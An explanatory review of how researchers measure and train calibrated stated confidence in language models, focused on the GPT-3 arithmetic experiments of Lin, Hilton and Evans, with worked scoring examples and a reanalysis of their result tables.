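# Teaching language models to state calibrated confidence in words

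## Calibration and the ways to read a model's confidence

A user can ask a large language model a question and also ask how likely its answer is to be right. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The question is "What is 952 – 55?", the answer is "897", and the confidence is "61%".

Someone who needs the result of a subtraction for a tax return would probably redo it if the model were 61% confident, and might not bother at 99%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the percentages are accurate, the least confident answers are the most likely to be wrong, and a system can skip them or pass them to a person. Accurate confidence matters even more where nobody can look up the answer, as with an economic forecast or an open problem in mathematics.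 It also matters because people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty and may trust an answer too much if it includes none, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) note in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

The single example cannot show whether 61% was a good number. The answer 897 is correct, but a model that is right 61% of the time is correct quite often. Only a large set of answers can show whether the percentages are accurate, and the usual name for that accuracy is calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

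Pr(the answer is correct | the confidence is p) = p.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this example, and most later work adopts its definition. Researchers can't check calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value from 0 to 1 and a test has a limited number of questions. They therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a calibrated model's points follow the diagonal. A model is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy, and the difference measures how overconfident it is.

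Calibration refers to a particular model on a particular set of questions. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two versions of a model, one right on 50% of questions and the other on 70%, that both give 60% confidence on every question. Their pooled answers look perfectly calibrated, even though each version is off by ten points. Pooling easy and hard questions can hide errors in the same way, which is why many experiments test a model on questions unlike those it was trained on, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

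### Tokens, strings and claims

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Papers often call these numbers log-probabilities, "logprobs" or, more loosely, "logits". The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.648.

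Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by at most one, so long answers tend to get low probabilities whether or not they are true. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.87 in this example. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) say in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

A deeper difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to strings, and many strings can express the same claim. Lin and colleagues note that when a person calls a vaccine likely to work, the confidence is about the vaccine, not the word "vaccine". Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the model gives 0.9 to the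 claim that the capital is Paris. Adding up the paraphrases works here because there are only two, but a complicated claim has too many possible wordings to list.

A model's probability is also split when a question has several right answers. One of the test questions in the GPT-3 paper asks for any prime number below 208. There are 46 of them, so a model that knew them all and chose evenly would give each about 2%, even though any answer it chose would be correct. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem. If the model only has to write a letter, each option is a single token, and its probability isn't split among paraphrases.

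The meaning of the token probabilities also depends on how the developer trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give responses that people prefer, and helps turn a base model into a chat model such as ChatGPT. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers typically train it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 if an automatic check finds the answer right and 0 otherwise.

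Training a base model to predict text pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. RLHF instead shifts probability towards the answers people prefer, which Tian and colleagues give as a reason to expect chat models' token probabilities to be poorly calibrated.

### Four readings of one answer

The literature uses four main ways to get a confidence out of a model.

Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, either a number such as "61%" or a word such as "medium". Papers call it verbalized confidence or verbalized probability. Researchers must convert a word to a number before they can score it. Lin and colleagues, for example, count "medium" as 0.5. Stated confidence applies to the claim the answer makes, so it isn't split among different ways of wording that claim. But it is also ordinary text, and a model could write "90%" merely because people often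 write that after an answer.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, with the weaknesses described above. The GPT-3 paper calls it the answer logit.

P(True) measures a model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question. They then showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether that answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". The wording of the answer no longer matters much, because the probability is now for a verdict on the answer. However, the method is sensitive to the prompt. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, and adding examples improved it. The GPT-3 paper trains a version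 of this measure, which it calls the indirect logit.

Sampling agreement measures a model's confidence without asking the model about it. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. If seven attempts out of ten give "Paris", the agreement is 70%. Answers must be counted by meaning, so Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same when each implies the other, and use a smaller language model to judge this. When they checked 300 of its judgments by hand, it was right on 92.7% for one set of questions and 95.5% for another.

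Agreement among repeated answers can expose only errors that vary from one sample to the next. For example, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. A misconception that the model absorbed in training and repeats every time gets an agreement score of 100%.

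Stated confidence and sampling agreement need only the text that the model returns, although agreement requires several runs per question. Token confidence and P(True) also need the probabilities behind the text. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, which can be downloaded and run locally, but access to them for a closed model depends on what the company chooses to return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a comparison of judging methods, reports that OpenAI's GPT models still returned token probabilities up to and including GPT-5.4, the newest one tested. Anthropic's Claude models had never returned them, and Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but had stopped by 3.1 Pro. Where the probabilities are missing, researchers can estimate them by sampling, as Tian and colleagues did with ten samples per question, which makes token confidence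 a kind of sampling agreement.

Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence in reasoning models. *VERDI* (2026), a paper on automated judging, reports that GPT-5.4-mini gives no token probabilities while its reasoning is switched on. Even with full access, it would be unclear which probabilities to use. According to *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), a reasoning model has no well-defined probability for its answer until it commits to one, and once the answer is in the text, the signal saturates because the last tokens only copy what the reasoning has settled. Stated confidence is easier to obtain from these models, which is partly why it attracts interest.

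Different readings of a model's confidence can disagree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for sampling agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did better than agreement on another measure, which counts the errors that remain if the model answers only the questions it is more confident about. Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods, and all the differences were within wide margins of error, but the results suggest that "the model's confidence" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the reading.

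### Scoring the confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers and 60% in the other five, and three answers in each group are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. The group at 90% has an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 0.3. The group at 60% has no gap. Each holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Here the ECE equals the overall overconfidence, which is the average confidence of 75% minus the accuracy of 60%. The two differ when some groups are overconfident and others are underconfident, because those gaps cancel in the averages but add up in the ECE.

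The result depends on how one groups the answers. Guo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. If nearly all of a model's stated confidences fall between 80% and 100%, most of those intervals stay empty. The GPT-3 paper instead puts equal numbers of answers in each group and takes the plain average of the gaps, which it calls the mean absolute deviation calibration error, or MAD. In the ten-answer example, the groups are already the same size, and the MAD is also 0.15. Papers don't use these names consistently. Kadavath and colleagues use groups of equal size and call the result ECE, while Tian and colleagues describe an ECE that squares the gaps. It is therefore safer to compare results within a paper than between papers.

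The Brier score uses individual answers instead of groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. The GPT-3 paper calls it mean squared error, or MSE. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squares and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The squares for the ten answers add up to 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285.

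Its main attraction is that honesty pays. Suppose an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected cost is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c equals p. A score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Without the squaring, for instance, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 if the model stated 60%, but only 0.40 if it stated 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. Later training methods base their rewards on proper scoring rules.

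The classical theory of proper scoring rules covers systems that output a number, but a language model outputs tokens that spell one. *ConfTuner* (2025) therefore extends the definition so that a proper scoring rule must favour the token closest to the true probability, such as "67%" for 0.667.

Even a perfectly calibrated model does not get a Brier score of zero, because the second term of the formula, p(1 − p), measures real uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. This term shrinks as the model becomes able to sort its answers into those that are almost certainly right and those that are almost certainly wrong.

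ECE is not a proper scoring rule. If the model states 60% for all ten answers, six of which are right, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.24. But because the percentage is the same for every answer, it doesn't help a reader tell which four to distrust.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The original example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs and lower confidence in another six, and the other twelve are ties. AUROC is therefore (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.5, so the split between 90% and 60% confidence doesn't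 help tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table adds two further cases, again with six right answers and four wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on three right and two wrong, 60% on three right and two wrong | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on four right and one wrong, 40% on two right and three wrong | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
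| 95% on all six right, 85% on all four wrong | 0.37 | 0.291 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but its percentages perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score is almost the same as that of the model in the first row, whose percentages don't separate them at all. A single score that combines calibration and informativeness can therefore hide which of the two is poor, so *CALIBER* (2026) and other recent papers report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC side by side. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC alone, on the grounds that stated percentages are often on the wrong scale and agreement over a few samples changes in coarse steps. That is reasonable for comparing signals, but AUROC doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

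The two failures also need different remedies. Someone who knew the pattern in the last row could read that model's "95%" as certain and its "85%" as wrong, and Guo and colleagues describe several ways to fit such corrections using a separate set of answers. These corrections cannot help with a model that states 60% every time.

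## How GPT-3 was trained to state a percentage on arithmetic questions

Base models get little training in writing accurate percentages, because few of the texts they learn from put an accurate probability after an answer. In May 2022, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI released the paper that the "897, 61%" example comes from. They trained GPT-3 to write a percentage after each of its answers to arithmetic questions, then tested whether the percentages stayed accurate on other kinds of arithmetic.

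Lin and colleagues name one precedent for a model stating its confidence in words. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen prompted GPT-3 with instructions and a few examples, and it attached expressions of confidence to its answers to simple trivia questions. Branwen did not train the model, and the test questions were of the same kind as the examples.

The GPT-3 paper doesn't cite a closer precedent, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020), which studied Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, BlenderBot confidently chose the feathers. The researchers asked it thousands of trivia questions and had people judge whether each answer was right and whether it sounded confident. BlenderBot got about 5% of the questions right but sounded confident on nearly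 30%, and only 13.7% of its confident answers were right.

Mielke and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate, from BlenderBot's internal state, the chance that an answer was right. They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rephrase an answer as confident or doubtful on command, and asked for the confident wording only when the estimate was above 37.5%. After this change, 38.9% of the confident answers were right. The chatbot sounded confident on only 72 of 3,793 questions, down from 1,062, and its overall accuracy barely changed.

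GPT-3 had to produce both the answer and the probability itself, whereas BlenderBot got the probability from a second network and only adjusted its wording to match. In the first version of their abstract, Lin and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They removed that sentence from the abstract when the paper appeared in a journal later that year. Whether the claim holds depends on whether BlenderBot, which was steered by a second network, counts as expressing its own uncertainty.

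### Why arithmetic

People hedge more on hard questions, and a model trained on human writing could look calibrated merely by copying this pattern. If GPT-3 also did worse on those questions, it could repeat the usual human level of doubt without using any information about its own reliability.

Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because GPT-3's mistakes there differ from people's. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at products such as 2 × 3 × 7. It answered 17 when asked for 6 + 5 + 7, and it got only 36% of questions of that type right. Most adults would be almost certain of their answer to such a sum, so if GPT-3 copied their confidence, it would be far too confident.

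Arithmetic is also convenient because a program can generate any number of questions and check the answers, and because adding digits usually makes a question harder.

The researchers built a set of 21 arithmetic tasks called CalibratedMath. They divided the tasks into sub-tasks by number of digits and by number format, such as "1000" or "1,000". They then sorted the tasks into three groups, one for training and two for testing.

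| Group | Use | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | Addition, subtraction, rounding, number sequences | What is 109 − 3? |
| Multi-answer | Test | 6 | 16 | Questions with several right answers | Name any perfect square smaller than 100 |
| Multiply-divide | Test | 8 | 71 | Multiplication, division, remainders, percentages, fractions | What is 25% of 1024? |

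The test groups differ from the training group, Add-subtract, in content and difficulty. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, where questions have several correct answers. If training taught GPT-3 only that its answers are usually wrong, it would be badly underconfident on Multi-answer. Multiply-divide was slightly harder for GPT-3 than Add-subtract, so low percentages would be well calibrated there.

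The experiment used the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers also tried smaller models, but they were so bad at arithmetic that stating 0% for every answer would have been reasonably well calibrated.

### Making the training labels

For each Add-subtract sub-task, the researchers generated 100 random questions and recorded GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 saw no worked examples and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The researchers kept these answers fixed for the rest of the experiment because they wanted to improve GPT-3's stated confidence, not its arithmetic.

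The researchers estimated the share of GPT-3's answers that were right in each sub-task, rounded it down to a whole percentage, and used it as the confidence for every answer in that sub-task. This produced about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's answer and a confidence. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples to write the confidence when given the question and answer.

If GPT-3 gets 19 out of 100 questions in a sub-task right, all 100 examples are labeled "19%", including the 19 it answered correctly. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to the nearest 100, giving 57,400, and the label is 19%. For 23 − 22, GPT-3 correctly answered 1, and the label is 91% because it got 91% of that type of subtraction right.

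Using GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task as the label is a simple way to get percentages between 0% and 100%. Labeling right answers "100%" and wrong ones "0%" might not produce them. For example, if GPT-3 could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones in the sub-task where 19% were right, it would learn to give "100%" a probability of 0.19 and "0%" a probability of 0.81. Greedy decoding would then output "0%" every time.

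A sub-task's accuracy is an imperfect label because a particular answer can be more or less likely to be right. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which could get a low label because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers. A model that reproduced every label would be calibrated on the training questions and could separate easy sub-tasks from hard ones, but it would give right and wrong answers within a sub-task the same confidence. In the sub-task where GPT-3 was 19% accurate, its Brier score would be 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.154, while a model that recognised its right answers could score 0.

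The type of question can be a good predictor of whether an answer is right. Mielke and colleagues could predict BlenderBot's correctness almost as reliably from the question alone as from the question and answer together.

Training for too long on these labels could make GPT-3 ignore useful differences between answers. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two questions from one sub-task. The model gets one right and one wrong, so both are labelled 50%. If it states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one, its confidence is perfect, but further training would push both percentages towards 50%.

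The researchers therefore tracked how closely GPT-3 matched the labels on the training set and the Brier score of its percentages against the actual outcomes there. As training went on, GPT-3 matched the labels more closely, but its Brier score levelled off or got worse, so they stopped training after about 2,700 examples. They did not use the test sets to choose the stopping point, though further training did not improve calibration on those sets either.

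Stopping training early limits the harm from the labels, but it doesn't give the model any information about individual answers. If the trained GPT-3 is more confident in 10 × 10 = 100 than in a typical product of two-digit numbers, it didn't learn that difference from the labels.

Reinforcement learning could avoid the problem by rewarding each percentage based on whether that particular answer was right. Lin and colleagues considered this more principled and flexible, but supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with a given target) was easier with the tools OpenAI offered.

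### Results on the test questions

During testing, the researchers scored each percentage against the correctness of that answer, not against the accuracy of its sub-task. In one example, they asked GPT-3 for any number smaller than 621. It answered 518 and stated a confidence of 45%. The answer was right, so the squared error was (0.45 − 1)², or about 0.30.

The researchers compared the stated percentages with three alternatives. One was the answer logit, the paper's version of token confidence, which needs no training. Another was the indirect logit, its version of P(True). They put "True" after each of GPT-3's right answers and "False" after each wrong one, fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict that word, and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. These labels are individual outcomes, so they avoid the flaw in the percentage labels. But the researchers couldn't use the same signal to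 decide when to stop training, because it relies on the labels differing from the outcomes.

The third alternative, a constant baseline, gives every answer the same probability. The researchers chose the value with the best Brier score on the training set.

The table shows all scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better. MSE is the Brier score, and MAD is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

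| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers, trained | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit, trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

The stated numbers did best on Multi-answer. They were still underconfident, with an average gap of 16 points, but the other methods were off by 31 points or more. Stating 50% for every answer would give an MSE of 25.0, better than either logit method achieved.

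On Multiply-divide, the two logit methods did much better than the stated numbers. The constant baseline had about the same MSE as the stated numbers and less than half their MAD. Its MAD was low because a constant is calibrated if it matches the model's average accuracy, and GPT-3's accuracy on these questions was close to its accuracy on the training questions. The stated numbers differed from actual accuracy by 19 points on average, which is large for a model that was supposed to have learned calibration. These scores don't support the paper's statement that stated confidence generalises well to both test sets.

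The constant baseline also makes it possible to work out GPT-3's average accuracy on each set. The best constant for the training set is the average accuracy there, and its MAD on a test set is the difference between the two accuracies. If the constant is c and the test accuracy is b, the formula from the previous section gives

MSE = (c − b)² + b(1 − b).

For Multi-answer, b(1 − b) is therefore 0.341 − 0.311², or about 0.244, which makes the accuracy about 58%. The same calculation gives about 18% for Multiply-divide. Both results imply an accuracy of about 26% on the training set, so they are consistent with each other.

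GPT-3 raised its stated confidence on the easier Multi-answer questions. Its accuracy there was 58%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 16.4 points on average, so its average confidence must have been at least 41%. The labels it had trained on averaged about 26%.

The averages also help show whether each method could tell right answers from wrong ones, though the paper doesn't measure this with AUROC. A method that stated the same confidence for every question would have an MSE of at least about 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide, even if that confidence were chosen with knowledge of the test accuracy. To get a lower MSE, a method must give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones on average.

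It helps to remove each method's calibration errors before comparing it with these constants. Shifting the percentages in each group up or down until the group's average confidence matched its accuracy would lower the MSE by the average of the squared gaps, which is at least the square of the MAD. The next table shows the highest MSE that could remain.

| Method | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
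|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers, after correction | 19.3 | 11.9 |
| Answer logit, after correction | 26.0 | 9.5 |
| Indirect logit, after correction | 19.0 | 11.2 |
| Best possible constant | 24.4 | 14.6 |

After this correction, the stated numbers beat the best constant on both test sets, so they contained information about which answers were right, even on Multiply-divide, where they were poorly calibrated. The indirect logit did about as well on both sets. It had done badly on Multi-answer before the correction because its probabilities were much too low overall, though it could still separate right answers from wrong ones. On Multi-answer, a user could rely more on the stated numbers without first collecting answers to correct them.

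Lin and colleagues think the indirect logit probably did worse on Multi-answer because their training made it harder to avoid overfitting, or adapting too closely to the training set. The answer logit had a different problem there because the model splits its probability among all the right answers to a question.

The comparison on Multi-answer is also fairly narrow. The set has only 16 sub-tasks, the paper gives no margins of error, and every question is short arithmetic in the same format as the training questions. The researchers note that content and format changed little between training and testing, and they suggest trying other subjects, such as history and biology, and other formats, such as chat and forecasting.

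### Training on the harder questions

The researchers also reversed the experiment by training GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and testing it on Add-subtract and Multi-answer. This time they reported results for confidence stated in words as well as in numbers.

| Method | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers, trained | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
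| Stated words, trained | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Answer logit, untrained | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Indirect logit, trained | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |

On Add-subtract, confidence stated in words had the lowest MAD of any method. Confidence stated in either words or numbers had a clearly lower MSE than the constant baseline.

The results on Multi-answer were much worse. Every method had a higher MSE than the 25.0 a model would get by always stating 50%. Lin and colleagues write that stated confidence again outperformed the other methods, which is true when the model stated it in words. When it used numbers, the MSE was slightly lower than the answer logit's, but the MAD was higher than for both the answer logit and the constant baseline.

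One reason is that GPT-3 got so few Multiply-divide questions right that labels above 50% hardly appeared in training, although most Multi-answer sub-tasks called for percentages above 50%. The results also suggest that the trained GPT-3 wrote only percentages that had appeared as training labels. For example, it wouldn't write "96%" if the labels had included "95%" and "97%" but not "96%".

GPT-3 seems to have learned a list of possible replies, whereas a person who learns to use percentages on hard questions can still say "96%" on an easy one. Training data for this method therefore need examples across the whole range of confidence, including easy questions that the model nearly always gets right.

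### Words instead of numbers

To train GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, the researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into five equal intervals and assigned a word to each. They first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". A sub-task with 19% accuracy would get the label "lowest". To score the words, they converted each to the midpoint of its interval, so "lowest" counted as 10% and "highest" as 90%.

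The researchers also tried replacing the words with five names: "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". The names worked very slightly better, so all the results the paper reports for words come from a model that wrote a name after each answer instead of an expression such as "high confidence".

The small difference suggests that the usual meanings of "low" and "high" didn't help GPT-3 much, since it could learn an arbitrary code for five levels of confidence about as well from the examples. A user would need the key to that code, but the researchers could easily replace the names with words or percentages in the model's output.

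Lin and colleagues tested a second way to read the model's confidence, which they call expected value decoding. It averages the values of the most likely replies, weighted by their probabilities, whereas greedy decoding uses only the single most likely reply. If the model gives equal probability to "medium" (50%) and "high" (70%), the result is 60%, a value that none of the five words stands for.

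| Stated confidence, trained on Add-subtract | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, greedy | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Numbers, expected value | 21.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 18.9 |
| Names, greedy | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Names, expected value | 26.0 | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.3 |

The researchers describe the performance of words and numbers as similar, but numbers did better on Multi-answer and words did better on Multiply-divide. With words, the MSE on Multiply-divide was 12.7 without any correction, which is lower than both the constant baseline and the best possible constant. This is better evidence that the training carried over to Multiply-divide than the results with numbers. No single version of the method did well on both sets, and someone choosing in advance wouldn't have known which to use.

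Expected value decoding helped the names most on Multi-answer, where it reduced the MSE from 29.0 to 26.0. But it requires the model's output probabilities, and not needing them is one of the main advantages of stated confidence.

Later researchers have worked with the words people normally use to express uncertainty, such as "probably". *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* also uses supervised fine-tuning, but on general question-answering data. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested expressed confidence unreliably in such words, although careful prompting helped.

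### Fifty examples in a prompt

The researchers also tested few-shot prompting, which puts examples of the task in the prompt and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model's parameters. Each example had an arithmetic question, GPT-3's answer, and GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task, given as the confidence. The prompt ended with a test question and GPT-3's answer, and GPT-3 had to supply the confidence.

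The experiments used between 1 and 50 examples, with a new random selection from the Add-subtract training set for every test question. When the examples stayed the same, GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent one, so the results depended heavily on which examples were chosen.

With only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 was visibly miscalibrated on both test sets. It began to improve at about 25 examples, and with 50 its calibration curves were close to those of the fine-tuned model, which was trained on about 2,700. A single long prompt therefore gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning, at least on these questions.

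The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the researchers used expected value decoding for the few-shot results and greedy decoding for the fine-tuned model. They note that the choice matters more when there are few examples. The curves therefore show that GPT-3's probabilities for the possible replies were nearly as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model's written percentages, but not that GPT-3 would have written equally good percentages itself.

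The 50 examples in the prompt contain very little information about which arithmetic questions GPT-3 finds difficult. They can cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks, and they include no multiplication, no division and no questions with several right answers. Lin and colleagues therefore doubt that GPT-3 learned to judge the difficulty of the test questions from the prompt. They suggest that it already had internal information related to whether its answers were right, and that the examples showed it how to express that information as a percentage.

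## Whether GPT-3 was reporting its own uncertainty

After training, GPT-3's stated confidence partly predicted which answers were right, even on kinds of arithmetic it had not trained on. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 already represented its own uncertainty before this training, and that the training taught it to put that uncertainty into words.

Lin and colleagues connect this question to honesty. They call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent any of it. In slides for a talk on the paper, they shorten this to a model that says something if and only if it believes it. They care about honesty for safety reasons, because an honest model could tell people if it had a mistaken or malign internal state, and people could then act on the warning.

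A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if that confidence matches what it represents internally. A model that accurately reports internal confidence that is too high is therefore honest but badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also be calibrated without being honest, by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. They think this is unlikely if the model is well calibrated on diverse questions. GPT-3 also makes odd mistakes in arithmetic, so it couldn't be well calibrated there by copying ordinary human doubt.

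However, GPT-3 could have learned to predict what an observer would say about its accuracy, rather than to report its own uncertainty. Each training label was GPT-3's accuracy on a sub-task, which an observer would give as its confidence after watching GPT-3 attempt 100 questions of that type. Short arithmetic questions are also a narrow test of calibration on "diverse" questions.

### Did it copy its token probabilities?

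The results on Multi-answer are good evidence that GPT-3 did not simply learn to write out the probability of its answer's tokens as a percentage. Each Multi-answer question has several right answers that share the token probability, so a conversion rule learned from questions with one right answer would give percentages that were far too low. GPT-3's stated percentages were also too low, but by much less.

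Lin and colleagues also compared the methods' errors on each sub-task of the other test set, Multiply-divide. Confidence stated in words and confidence stated in numbers had highly correlated errors, but these correlated only modestly with the errors of token confidence. They conclude that GPT-3 must have used more information than its token probabilities contain.

A modest correlation between the errors of stated confidence and token confidence doesn't show that GPT-3 used more information than token confidence contains, because it could also have used less. On Multiply-divide, token confidence had a better Brier score than confidence stated in either numbers or words, so GPT-3 would have done better by copying it. Comparing errors is also an indirect test, because two methods can use the same information but scale it differently and make quite different errors. Comparing the two confidence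 percentages for each answer would have been more direct.

### Did it learn surface cues?

GPT-3 might instead have learned rules of thumb, such as giving lower percentages to questions with longer numbers. To test this, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same questions and labels. Its only inputs were the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

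They also trained a linear probe to test for information that GPT-3 might have had before the confidence training. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something from another model's internal representation. This one took an embedding of each question and answer, which is a long list of numbers representing the text, and predicted whether the answer was right.

The paper compares both models with a single set of scores for "verbalized probability". These scores match those of the version that stated its confidence in words, although the paper's main results use the version that used numbers. The table includes both versions, with all scores multiplied by 100 as before.

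| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Stated numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Regression on surface cues | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

Confidence stated in words and confidence stated in numbers both have a lower MSE than the regression on both test sets, so the paper's conclusion that these cues can't fully explain the results still holds. But on Multi-answer, the MSE for words is only 0.7 points lower than the regression's. Numbers do much better than the regression there, but their MAD on Multiply-divide is slightly worse. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

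Correcting for calibration errors, as in the previous section, narrows the gap further on Multi-answer. The regression's MSE falls to 20.0 or less, compared with 19.3 or less for stated numbers and 24.4 for the best possible constant, so the surface cues helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The regression probably erred mainly because its percentages stayed near the low average of the training labels, whereas GPT-3 raised its confidence on the easier questions.

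The regression was also a weak baseline. Multiplication and division don't appear in the training set, so it couldn't learn how hard they are for GPT-3. A language model is trained on plenty of text that treats multiplication as harder than addition, and could use that information without assessing its own answers. In their slides, Lin and colleagues answer the question about surface cues with "Not for heuristics we tested", which is about as much as the experiment supports.

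### Did it use what it already knew?

The probe's results on Multiply-divide suggest that GPT-3's embeddings contain information about whether an answer is right. The probe beat the model that stated its confidence in numbers on both measures, so Lin and colleagues' claim that it did worse than the model that stated its confidence is true only of the version that used words. On Multi-answer, the probe's MSE was higher than even that of the regression on surface cues.

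The researchers also projected the embeddings for Multiply-divide onto two dimensions, where right and wrong answers formed reasonably separate groups. They had to train this projection, and the groups separated gradually over five passes through the data. The probe is better evidence because they tested it on a different kind of arithmetic from the one they trained it on.

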